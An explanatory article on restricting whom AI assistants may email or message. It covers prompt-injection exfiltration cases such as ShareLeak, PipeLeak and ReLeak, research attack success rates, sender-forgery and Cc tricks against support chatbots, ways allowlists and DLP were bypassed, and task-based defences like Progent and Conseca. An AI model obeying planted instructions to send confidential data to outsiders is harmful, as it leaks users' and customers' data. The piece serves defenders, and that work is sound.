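# Recipient restrictions on AI assistants' email and messaging actions

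## How a hijacked assistant mails data out

Recipient restrictions limit who an AI assistant may write to, for example only colleagues or an approved list of addresses. An assistant here means any AI system that reads a user's or an organisation's data and can act through tools, including what vendors call agents, copilots and flows. Many assistants can both read and send email, chat messages and calendar invitations. An attacker who takes control of one can have it look up confidential material and send it to someone not entitled to it, which security specialists call exfiltration. Recipient restrictions do not prevent the takeover, but they limit where the assistant can send messages afterwards.

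An attacker can take control of an assistant without breaking into anything. The assistant's language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched emails or documents as one long text, and models have no dependable way of telling which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as an email or a form entry, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send mail to it, but has no password and no access to the victim's device or mail server.

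### The send tool and its recipients

A language model sends an email by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its fields. Ordinary software then carries out the request. The function for sending messages, called the send tool, has fields such as recipient, subject and body. The model fills these in from the text it has been given, so an injected instruction can supply the recipient's address just as the user could.

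Email has three recipient fields. "To" holds the main addressees, "Cc" (carbon copy) holds people who are being kept informed, and "Bcc" (blind carbon copy) holds recipients whom the others cannot see. All of them get the same content. A rule that checks only the To field therefore offers little protection, because an attacker can have the assistant put a colleague in To and an outside address in Bcc.

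An email lists its visible recipients in its header, the lines at the top that a mail program displays. The mail server delivers to a separate list, the envelope, which the sending software gives it address by address under SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers. The software normally builds the envelope from the To, Cc and Bcc fields and leaves the Bcc line out of the copies that recipients see. But SMTP does not require the two lists to match, so a message whose header shows only the finance department can also go to a stranger, and nobody reading finance's copy would know. A recipient restriction therefore has to check either the envelope or every field used to build it.

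Some assistants also split sending into two calls. In the mailbox operations that Wu and colleagues describe, the first call creates a draft with its recipient, subject and body and returns an ID, and the second sends the draft using its ID. The second call contains no address, so any check at that point has to fetch the draft and read its recipients.

### ShareLeak

The security company Capsule Security found a real case in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a platform on which organisations build their own assistants. Capsule named the flaw ShareLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2026-21520. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) both give the sequence that Capsule demonstrated:

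1. The attacker fills in a public-facing form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists, and types instructions into an ordinary field such as "comments". The text imitates a system message, the kind that normally comes from the assistant's developer.
2. The assistant processes the submission. Copilot Studio joins the comment directly onto the assistant's own instructions, with no filtering in between.
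3. The assistant follows the planted text. It queries the SharePoint Lists connected to it and collects customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.
4. The assistant calls its Outlook email action, with the attacker's outside address as the recipient. *A recipient restriction would have stopped the attack here.*
5. Outlook sends the message, and the attacker has the records.

A rule that permits sending only inside the organisation would have blocked the call in step 4, provided that software outside the model applied it. Such software compares the address with a list of domains, so no wording in the comment field can change the result. VentureBeat's advice to administrators included this measure. The first three steps would still have happened, leaving the assistant under the attacker's direction, with customer records loaded and access to any other tools it had.

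During Capsule's testing, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was still sent out. Data loss prevention (DLP) controls, which inspect a transfer's content, labels or destination and can block it, did not trigger. According to VentureBeat, this was because the email went through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as an authorised operation. The assistant had permission to send mail through Outlook, and only the recipient's address made this message a theft.

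Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. CSO Online reported that Microsoft made the fix on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), was published on 22 January and rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, for an attack over the network that needs no account or user action. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists no exploitation. VentureBeat nonetheless advised organisations with form-triggered assistants to search their logs from 24 November to 15 January for signs of compromise. The flaw may well be older than that window, which starts on the day Capsule found it.

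Microsoft's record confirms that an outsider could obtain sensitive information, but describes the flaw in one generic sentence. The details about SharePoint, Outlook and DLP come from Capsule's tests. Capsule had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, since it published those details on 15 April 2026, the same day it announced $7 million in funding for a product that guards against such attacks (Capsule Security, 2026). Still, the mechanism is not unusual. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes an earlier hijacking of a Copilot Studio assistant, in that case by email, and warns against letting messages from just anyone trigger an assistant.

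Capsule demonstrated a similar attack, PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Instructions in a public sales-lead form led the assistant to retrieve customer records in bulk and email them out. Salesforce had already responded to an earlier attack, ForcedLeak, by enforcing an allowlist of trusted web addresses. According to Capsule's research, PipeLeak bypassed the allowlist by using email, which it did not cover.

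An attacker may not need the assistant to send email at all. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads work emails, chats and files. Each began with an incoming email that the victim never had to open. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November. A rule about email recipients would not have stopped any of these attacks, because none of them sent the data by email.

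### Why the model's refusal is not enough

One alternative is to rely on the model to refuse, and models often do refuse crude attacks. Wu and colleagues tried four standard templates, which more or less order the assistant to drop its task and do something else, and these succeeded in only 4.58% to 8.13% of trials.

The paper's own attack instead uses a malicious email containing forged technical notices, like those a mail system sends when a mailbox is full or a delivery fails, and a plausible maintenance procedure. The procedure presents the attacker's goal, such as forwarding private messages to an outside address, as a repair the assistant must make before it can carry out the user's request. The assistant then forwards the mail to unblock its task, so the attack doesn't require it to abandon that task.

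The researchers tested this on six models from six vendors, each running in four software frameworks for building assistants. The attacks had four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing messages to the victim's contacts, giving the user a false answer, and cluttering or deleting mail. The researchers tried five attack emails for each combination of model, framework and goal, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by what happened outside the model, so a theft counted only if the sensitive email arrived in the attacker's inbox. The attack succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.54%. Success rates ranged from 57.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

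Of the 127 trials in which the attack failed, 48 failed because the model ignored the forged notice or did not accept the proposed repair, and another 16 ended in an explicit refusal. The model therefore ignored or rejected the attack in 64 of all 480 trials, about 13%. The other 63 failed for other reasons, such as a wrong tool call, a missing permission or a request for the user's confirmation.

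The team then attacked 63 real email applications, using test mailboxes with invented data. They hijacked the assistant in every application with all six models, but not on every attempt. They kept trying until the first success, which took 1.84 attempts on average with Gmail mailboxes. A real attacker can do the same, since sending another email is free. In 57 of the 63 applications, the assistant could act without asking the user to confirm each action.

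Wu and colleagues also measured how much various defences helped across the same 480 trials:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Warnings in the prompt, or marks around untrusted text (four methods) | 71.25–72.92% |
| A language model that screens for injections (three methods) | 69.58–71.04% |
| An instruction to distrust unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
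| AlignmentCheck, which audits the assistant's steps for drift from its task | 37.50% |
| Progent, which enforces task-based permissions on tool calls | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, the researchers' own prototype | 0.00% |

Most defences that work on the text barely changed the attack's success rate, while those that examine what the assistant is about to do cut it by roughly half or more. EmailStateGuard first checks with the mail provider that the claimed fault exists, then checks whether the tool, the recipient and the scope of the operation fit the user's task. Its success rate of zero for the attack is impressive, but the researchers built the prototype against their own attack, and the result does not separate the effect of the recipient check from that of the fault check.

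The trials also did not include a plain allowlist. If software refuses every message to the attacker's address, the theft attacks fail by definition, because nothing arrives in that inbox. The same rule would not prevent false answers or deleted mail, which require no outgoing message, and it might well let through phishing sent to contacts on the approved list.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote an email, and they won if it evaded the defences and made the assistant call its send tool with a specified destination and content. At the hardest level, the content had to include a confidential profit forecast from another email. Of 208,095 distinct attack texts, only about 3,000 both triggered the tool and evaded the defences, and combining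 several defences made success much rarer. But when the organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini.

Newer models look better on some tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues generated 500 fresh attacks from the patterns that had won, and only 10 succeeded against GPT-5.2. But Wu and colleagues' forged error notices succeeded against the same model in 58 of 80 trials. The set-ups differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but an administrator who had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated how safe the model was. A model's record against known attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle new kinds. The main argument for checking the recipient's address is that the check does not depend on recognising the attack.

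### The question that decides a rule's value

The argument has a gap because the attacker can choose a different address. In ShareLeak and in the theft trials, the data went to an address that belonged to the attacker. An attacker who knows about the restriction will look for an address that the rule allows and whose mail they can read. The rule keeps the attacker from receiving data by email only if no such address exists.

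Administrators write down *A* when they configure the rule, but they have no such list for *R*. It can include a colleague's account that the attacker has taken over, an internal mailbox that forwards its mail elsewhere, or a group address with a forgotten outside member. The effective audience of an address is everyone who ends up able to read a message sent there. A recipient restriction keeps mailed data from the attacker only if the attacker is outside the effective audience of every allowed address.

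Some assistants can write to an attacker's address by design. For example, an assistant that acknowledges form submissions has to write to whoever filled in the form, and in ShareLeak that person was the attacker.

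## Choosing who the assistant may write to

Before choosing a rule, an administrator needs a list of every way the assistant can share information with someone else. A rule that covers only new email leaves the other ways unrestricted.

| Action | Who receives the content |
|---|---|
| New mail | Everyone in To, Cc and Bcc |
| Reply | The sender, or whatever address the sender put in the Reply-To header |
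| Reply-all | Everyone in the original's From, To and Cc fields |
| Forward | New recipients, who get the original text and usually its attachments |
| Calendar invitation | Every invitee, who can read the title and description |
| Chat post | Everyone in the channel, including guests and often people who join later |
| Sharing notice | The person named or, with an anonymous link, anyone who has the link |
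| Scheduled or triggered run | Whoever the run's send action names, with no user watching |
| New mailbox rule, group member or delegate | Someone new, for mail that arrives afterwards |

Sending, replying and forwarding are often separate functions. One mail server for assistants, listed on the directory Glama, has separate tools for sending, replying, replying to all and forwarding, so a check on the send tool alone would miss the other three. AgentMail, an email service for AI assistants, takes the safer approach of applying its send lists to every way of sending a message, including replies, forwards and saved drafts (*How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?*).

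Attackers can also use less obvious paths than email. The Jerusalem Post reported on demonstrations in which Zenity's researchers made Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot leak conversations through calendar events as well as email. In another demonstration, fake service requests in Salesforce redirected customer communications to addresses the researchers controlled. After that change, the company's ordinary mail carries the data out, so the assistant doesn't have to send anything. For file sharing, a community search on KQL Search looks for cases where an assistant outputs secrets, such as access keys, shortly before someone creates an anonymous link or sends a sharing invitation.

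Runs without a user should have a separate entry because nobody is there to notice a strange recipient. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance assistant that automatically processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox, so anyone who knows the address can start it.

### Finding assistants whose recipient the model fills in

The next step is to find the assistants in which the model, rather than the builder, chooses the recipient. Microsoft (2026) lists email exfiltration among ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio. Builders often add an email action for testing or notifications and never restrict its recipient field. Microsoft provides two ready-made searches for this problem in Defender, its security product.

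The first, *Copilot Studio AI Agents - Sending email to external mailboxes*, takes the organisation's domains from its user accounts and compares them with the address in each send action. It covers Outlook, Gmail, SendGrid and several other mail services. But it checks only addresses a builder typed into the To field, so it misses outside addresses in Cc or Bcc and any recipient the model supplies.

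The second, *Copilot Studio AI Agents - Sending email to AI controlled input values*, looks for recipients that the model supplies. It flags an assistant that chooses its own actions and has Outlook's standard send action if the builder left all of that action's fields blank.

Some assistants show up in neither search. If a builder types a fixed subject line but lets the model fill in the To field, the second search skips the assistant because one field has a value, and the first skips it because there is no fixed address to compare. An attacker could make this assistant write to anyone. The second search also doesn't cover Outlook's separate action for sending from a shared mailbox.

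Saved copies of these searches need rewriting as well. According to Microsoft, Defender's features for securing assistants have required an Agent 365 licence since 1 July 2026, and a new table replaces the one that the old searches query. Microsoft keeps its current searches in the Defender portal under Investigation & response > Hunting > Advanced hunting, on the Queries tab under AI Agents. An administrator can close the gap between the two searches by listing every assistant with its tools:

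```
AgentsInfo
| summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AgentId
| where LifecycleStatus != "Deleted"
| project Name, Owners, DeclaredTools, Triggers, RawAgentInfo
```

The first three lines are Microsoft's starter query, and the last selects columns that Microsoft documents for the table. DeclaredTools shows what each assistant can call, and Triggers shows what starts it. For each assistant with a mail tool, the administrator opens the tool's settings and checks who fills in To, Cc and Bcc.

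Maester, an open-source tool that tests Microsoft 365 settings, checks for the same problem in test MT.1116. The test reads from Dataverse, the database behind Copilot Studio, so it does not depend on the Defender table. *Add Copilot Studio support to Maester* (lnfernux, 2026) describes the set-up, which involves adding the environment's Dataverse address to Maester's configuration file, granting read access to four tables, and then running `Connect-Maester -Service Graph,Dataverse` followed by `Invoke-Maester -Tag AIAgent`.

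Maester's test MT.1116 is titled *AI agents should not send email with AI-controlled inputs*, but it doesn't check who fills in the recipient. Its code, *Test-MtAIAgentEmailExfiltration*, searches each assistant's tool details for phrases such as "Office 365 Outlook" and "Send an email", and fails the assistant if it finds one. Maester's documentation advises restricting recipients to a fixed list, but an assistant restricted this way will still fail the test. The phrases don't include Gmail or SendGrid, so an assistant that sends through either may pass. The test is best used as a quick way to list assistants that have an Outlook tool.

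On other platforms, the administrator can read the definition of each send tool and check whether the model can write to its recipient fields.

### Rules that fix or list the recipients

The table lists the usual rules from strictest to loosest. The order is approximate because a replies-only rule allows replies to outsiders, which an internal-only rule would block. All of these rules are fixed in advance, unlike rules that software generates for each task.

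| Rule | The message goes out only if | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No send tool, or drafts only | A person sends it | All unattended sending |
| Fixed recipients | The builder set To, Cc and Bcc | Any message whose recipient varies |
| Exact-address allowlist | Every recipient's full address is on the list | Mail to new people until someone adds them |
| Domain allowlist or internal-only rule | Every recipient's domain is on the list | Mail to customers and suppliers outside it |
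| Replies only | Every recipient is already in the thread | New messages, and bringing in a colleague |
| First-contact rule | Every recipient has corresponded with the user before | First messages to new contacts |
| Address-provenance rule | Every recipient has appeared in a message header | Mail to addresses found only in a contract, signature or form |
| Blocklist | No recipient is on the list | Almost nothing |

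Removing the send tool stops every leak by email, whatever the injected text contains. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes the three modes of Proton Bridge MCP, a program that connects assistants to Proton Mail accounts. In "readonly" mode the assistant can't change anything. In "organise" mode it can file, label and draft, but its tool list leaves out the five tools that send mail. In "full" mode it has every tool. The program's developer argues that removing a tool is safer than offering it and then refusing to run it, because the refusal stays in the conversation, where an attacker can use injected text to try to persuade the model to get around it.

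Having the assistant draft messages is a weaker safeguard than giving it no send tool, because it relies on the user to read the recipient line. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes an email containing invisible text aimed at Chrome's built-in assistant. When the victim used the assistant to write a reply, the assistant routed a copy to the attacker's address, along with a security code. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

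If the builder fixes the recipient, the assistant can send messages unattended without the model choosing who gets them. This suits notifications and daily reports. Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings* describes how a builder can restrict a program's email function to one destination address or a list of allowed addresses. With neither setting, the program can write to any verified destination address in the account. The builder should fix Cc and Bcc as well as To, or leave them out of the tool.

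An exact-address allowlist lets the assistant choose only among known recipients. Sample code from Nylas, which sells an email interface for software, shows the basic check. It gathers the addresses from To, Cc and Bcc, removes stray spaces, converts them to lower case and rejects the whole message if any address fails the check. The sample compares domains, but Nylas notes that developers can use a list of full addresses instead.

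Products treat an empty allowlist differently. In the Nylas sample, an empty list blocks all recipients. On AgentMail, an allowlist takes effect only once it has an entry, so an empty one restricts nothing.

An allowlist can also fail if the checking software and the mail server read an address differently. Email addresses may contain comments in parentheses, which mail servers discard. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a similar mismatch, in which an attacker hid a victim's address inside such a comment. The mail system delivered to the attacker, while a company's database picked out the hidden address and returned the victim's profile. The checking software should refuse addresses that contain comments, and the mail server should receive exactly the address that passed the check.

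A domain allowlist takes less upkeep because it covers new colleagues automatically. An internal-only rule is a domain allowlist that contains just the organisation's own domains. The software has to compare the whole domain. If it checks only how the address ends, a rule for example.com also allows notexample.com, which an attacker can register. Listing a public mail service such as gmail.com allows messages to anyone who opens an account there. As Nylas points out, a message can still go to the wrong person at an allowed domain.

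Neither kind of allowlist suits an assistant that has to write to strangers, such as a sales tool that contacts new prospects. For that case, Nylas advises dropping the domain check and relying on caps on sending volume, human approval and detection of unusual recipients.

A blocklist does little against a deliberate attacker, who can create a new address in minutes. It works better as a set of exceptions to an allowlist. Sluice is a filter for assistants' outgoing mail, and its *Recipient Rules* gives the example of allowing a customer's domain but blocking its chief executive's address. The feature is off until an administrator configures it, and To, Cc and Bcc have separate settings.

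### Rules based on earlier correspondence

The remaining rules use the mailbox's history instead of a list. They need less upkeep, but an outsider can change the history by sending an email.

A replies-only rule can let the assistant write to the sender alone or to everyone in the thread. Cloudflare's *Workers API* applies the narrower version to programs that answer incoming mail. The program can reply only once to each message, only to its sender and only from the domain that received it. The message must also pass DMARC, which checks that the domain in the visible From address authorised it. According to Cloudflare's *Threaded replies now possible in Email Workers* (2025), the company had AI assistants in mind when it introduced these replies.

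Nylas recommends a similar design. The model writes the body and ordinary software takes the recipients from the original message, so an instruction in the email's text can't add another address. However, Nylas also accepts the Reply-To address, which the sender can set to anything.

Replies-only rules work poorly when anyone may write to the assistant. Zenity showed this with a replica of a customer-service assistant that McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the replica received an email containing an injection and emailed the attacker a response containing customer data. The attacker had started the thread, so a replies-only rule would have allowed the response. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio assistants on the internet. The injection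 they used no longer works.

A first-contact rule depends on what counts as earlier correspondence. If incoming mail counts, an attacker qualifies by sending one message, which can also carry the injection. The rule is much stronger if it counts only people the user has written to. Messages the assistant sent on its own shouldn't count either, because a single automatic acknowledgement would make the attacker an approved contact.

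Proton Bridge MCP's address-provenance rule restricts recipients according to where the software has found their addresses. The software accepts an address from a From, To, Cc or Reply-To header. It refuses one that has appeared only in body text or an attachment, and the model cannot override this through its tool call. The account's owner can approve such an address in a configuration file that the assistant cannot access.

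The rule blocks the simplest form of the attack, in which a message tells the assistant to forward invoices to an address given in the text. Strangers can also write headers, though Considus presents the addresses in them as belonging to real correspondents. An attacker gets past the rule by sending the message from the address where they want the data, or by putting that address in Cc. The only drawback for the attacker is that the user may notice an unfamiliar name in the header. The rule is more useful when the injection arrives in a shared document or a web form, where there may be no header for the attacker to fill in.

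### Forged senders

All the correspondence rules rely on knowing who sent a message, but an email's sender can write anything in the From line. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented attacks that exploit this in customer-service chatbots. Many of these chatbots email customers a transcript of the chat, and in one case the customer could continue the conversation by replying to that email. According to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties within a few weekends. They don't say how many chatbots they tested, so it is unclear how common the flaws are.

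In the simplest attack, the attacker forged the victim's address in the From line and put their own address in Cc. The chatbot treated the message as the victim's, so the attacker could ask for the victim's account details. The reply would normally go only to the victim, but some chatbots also copied everyone in Cc. A rule that allows replies to anyone in the thread would have allowed the copy to the attacker, because the Cc line had already added them to the thread.

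Another version got past checks on the sender. The attacker listed two From addresses, their own and the victim's, and added a Sender header. The authentication software checked the attacker's domain, which passed. The chatbot then looked up the victim's account and sent the answer to the attacker's address in the Sender header. Software can prevent this by rejecting messages with more than one From address, and by using the authenticated address both to look up the account and to send the reply.

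Even under Cloudflare's stricter rule, a program could send one person's data to someone else if it looks up an account by the visible From address but replies to the envelope's sender address. The "from" value that Cloudflare gives the program is the envelope address, while DMARC authenticates the visible one. A message can pass DMARC even if the two addresses have different domains.

Requiring a DMARC pass stops simple forgery of domains that use DMARC. Splitjar, a service that processes emailed receipts, applies this test strictly. It accepts a pass only if its own trusted mail server recorded it, since an attacker could write a fake result into the headers. It holds a message for review if the result is "fail" or "none", which means the sender's domain publishes no DMARC policy.

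But an email can pass DMARC and still carry an attacker's instruction. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker can do this with a victim's out-of-office reply. The attacker forges the support desk's address and emails the victim with an instruction in the subject line. The victim's mail server automatically replies to the real support desk, repeating the subject. The support desk's chatbot then receives a genuine, signed email from the victim that contains the attacker's instruction. The chatbot's reply goes to the victim, so the attacker doesn't receive any data, but the chatbot may carry out the instruction, for example by sending money. Recipient restrictions don't cover such actions. An assistant that acts on email should ignore automatic replies.

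An attacker can also enter conversations they have never seen. Some support systems give each case an email address with a number in it. In De Ceukelaire's method, the attacker blind-copies one message to a hundred consecutive case addresses, and it lands in whichever cases are open. In the write-up, the assistant leaks the case through a web address, but if the system then counts the attacker as a participant, a rule that lets the assistant write to anyone in the thread would let it email the attacker too. It is therefore safer to let the assistant reply only to the authenticated sender and add other recipients only from an allowlist.

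### Ten messages through four rules

To compare the rules, suppose Dana works in finance at a company whose domain is example.com, and her assistant can read her mail and files. The exact-address allowlist contains her colleague Lee, the finance group and an outside accountant. The internal-only rule allows any address at example.com. The replies-only rule allows anyone in the From, To or Cc field of the message being answered, without a DMARC check. The provenance rule allows any address that has appeared in a header in Dana's mailbox.

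Messages 1 to 5 are legitimate. Messages 6 to 10 carry confidential data that an attacker has told the assistant to send.

| Message | Exact-address allowlist | Internal-only | Replies only | Address provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply to Lee | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| 2. New report to the finance group | Sent | Sent | False block | Sent |
| 3. Reply to a new customer | False block | False block | Sent | Sent |
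| 4. New message to the accountant | Sent | False block | False block | Sent |
| 5. New message to a supplier whose address is only in a PDF | False block | False block | False block | False block |
| 6. New message to an outside address named only in a shared document | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 7. Reply to an attacker who wrote from their own address | Blocked | Blocked | Leak | Leak |
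| 8. Reply-all to a message forged in Lee's name, with the attacker in Cc | Blocked | Blocked | Leak | Leak |
| 9. Reply to Lee's real account, which the attacker has taken over | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| 10. New message to an old internal mailbox that forwards outside, and that Dana once wrote to | Blocked | Leak | Blocked | Leak |
| **Correct blocks** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |
| **Missed leaks** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** |
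| **False blocks** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

The totals depend on which messages are chosen, and the allowlist would score far worse for an assistant that mostly answers customers. An administrator can get more realistic figures by running the assistant in a mode that records each intended recipient without sending anything. Nylas suggests doing this for at least 14 days before an assistant goes live.

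For Dana, the exact-address allowlist works better than the internal-only rule. It allows messages to the accountant and excludes the old mailbox that nobody remembered was forwarding mail, but someone has to maintain the list.

Adding a DMARC check to the replies-only rule would block message 8 if example.com uses DMARC, but it would not block message 7. The attacker in message 7 wrote from a domain they control, just as the customer in message 3 did. A rule that uses only addresses and message history can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the assistant is replying to a stranger who wrote first. Dana could extend her allowlist to permit replies to any authenticated sender. That would let message 3 through and leave only one false block, but message 7 would become a second leak.

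An organisation that needs to answer strangers can divide the work between two assistants. One answers the public and has no access to confidential files, while the other reads the files and writes only to addresses on the allowlist.

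## Rules that depend on the task or on the data in the message

A fixed list allows the same recipients for every task. When Dana asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant has no reason to send anything, but her allowlist would still let a hijacked assistant email her files to the outside accountant. When she asks it to send a contract to a new supplier and types the address herself, the list blocks the message. She could add the supplier, but then the assistant could write to the supplier during every later task.

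Researchers have tried two ways around this. One determines the allowed recipients from the user's request, before the assistant reads anything an attacker might have written. The other allows a recipient only if that person already has permission to read every source used to write the message.

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 short tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Testers pair a task with an attacker's goal and plant the attacker's instructions in something the assistant will read. They record how often the assistant completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds.

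AgentDojo's attack success rate doesn't measure recipient restrictions directly, because some of its goals involve no message. One goal is to make the assistant visit a web address, and another is only to make it include a certain sentence in its answer. What an internal-only rule can do depends on the goal:

| The attacker wants the assistant to | Effect of an internal-only rule |
|---|---|
| Email or message someone outside the organisation | Stops it |
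| Email or message a colleague | Lets it through |
| Invite an outsider to a meeting | Stops it if the rule covers invitations |
| Visit a web address | None |
| Change a bank payment | None |
| Include a sentence in its answer to the user | None |

The overall rates below don't separate these cases, so they can't show how many attacks an internal-only rule would have stopped.

### Taking the recipient from the user's request

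Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a Google prototype that writes new rules for every task:

1. The user makes a request.
2. A separate language model reads the request, the descriptions of the tools and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of known addresses. It doesn't read the text of emails or files.
3. That model writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can check.
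4. The assistant starts work, and ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules.

An email containing injected instructions can still hijack the assistant in step 4, but it can't change the rules, because the model that wrote them never received the email.

In the paper's example, Alice asks the assistant to reply to urgent work emails. The rules let it send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbid deleting anything. These rules restrict recipients no more than an internal-only rule would, and may restrict them less, because the printed pattern matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address and would also accept an address at work.com.example.net. If the developer trusts the company's address list, the model can narrow the rule to a single team's address. But an address can contain instructions, so the developer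 should trust only addresses from a domain that the organisation controls.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks they wrote, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and a simulated computer with ten users. They also planted an email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be sent to the employee's own company address. They averaged the task figures over five runs.

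| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without rules, the assistant forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". An internal-only rule would have allowed it every time, since the address was inside the company. The test is small and uses a single planted email, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

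Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, use a stricter rule. A model copies key facts from the user's request, such as recipients and account numbers, into a small table called PreambleData. Another model then writes rules that refer to the table. For email, the central line is:

```
CONSTRAINT SendEmailInput.recipient = PreambleData.authorized_recipient_email
```

The software compares the two addresses before it runs the send tool. If the task doesn't call for any email, as with Dana's inbox summary, the rule compares the recipient with a dummy value that no real address matches, so the assistant can't send any mail.

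But the researchers tell the rule-writing model to restrict only the main recipient field, because their software can't handle rules on Cc and Bcc and would block all mail if it encountered one. The email tool in their tests has both fields, so an attacker could use Bcc to get around the rule. Anyone adopting this design should remove the two fields or refuse any call that fills them in.

### When the request doesn't name the recipient

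Users often leave the assistant to find the recipient's address. For example, a user might say "send the report to whoever asked for it" or "do the tasks in Alice's email". The assistant then has to take the recipient from text that an attacker could have written.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handle this by updating the rules as the assistant works. Progent's rules name a tool and the values allowed in its fields, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. In their running example, the user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

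1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. A model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and sending Slack messages.
3. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name, "alice". The model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call.

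Progent automatically applies an update to its rules only if the proposed rules allow no tool call that the current rules forbid. A logic program called an SMT solver checks this condition. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

The solver can detect that a permission is new, but not whether the user would want it. The Slack permission in step 2 and a permission to email the attacker would both count as expansions, so the approver has to tell them apart. Between steps 2 and 3, the assistant may also message anyone on Slack. An injection that arrived then could make the model narrow the rule to the attacker's name instead of Alice's. Progent would accept that change automatically because it only removes permissions.

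Environment Steering has a separate rule for addresses that the assistant must look up. The address has to appear in the text the assistant read, and a language model checks that an injection didn't put it there. An attacker can pass the first check by writing their address in an email the assistant reads, so the rule then depends on the language model's check.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's successor to Conseca, a system that limits where new permissions can come from. If Dana asks the assistant to do the tasks on a particular web page, Sapien first allows the assistant only to fetch that page, then writes rules for the tasks listed there. An email that the assistant reads along the way can't add permissions, because Dana didn't tell the assistant to take instructions from it. The page remains a risk because someone who can edit it can add a task without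 needing an injection.

This helped with an AgentDojo task in which the user asked the assistant to carry out a to-do list received by email. A simpler system, which chose a set of tools at the start, had ruled out sending email because of the risk of exfiltration, so the assistant couldn't send a reply that the to-do list required. Sapien allowed the reply, but only to the sender.

Ambiguous requests are harder to handle. If Dana says "reply to Bob" and her inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either, even though one may be an attacker using the name. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they mean. Showing Dana the full addresses and waiting for her choice would solve this problem, but it would interrupt her.

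### Results for rules based on the request

In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the assistant remained about as good at completing tasks. They used GPT-4o both as the assistant and to write the rules, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. With only the first set of rules, which are based on the user's request alone, attack success was 2.5%, so those rules provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

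Progent also helped with assistants that were already harder to hijack. With Claude Sonnet 4, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

A company can add permanent rules to Progent, which checks them before the rules for the task. If a permanent rule explicitly allows a call, Progent skips the task's rules. A permanent rule that allows email to colleagues would therefore let a hijacked assistant email a colleague even when its task is only to summarize an inbox. An administrator who wants a fixed allowlist as an outer limit should write it as a ban on every address that isn't on the list.

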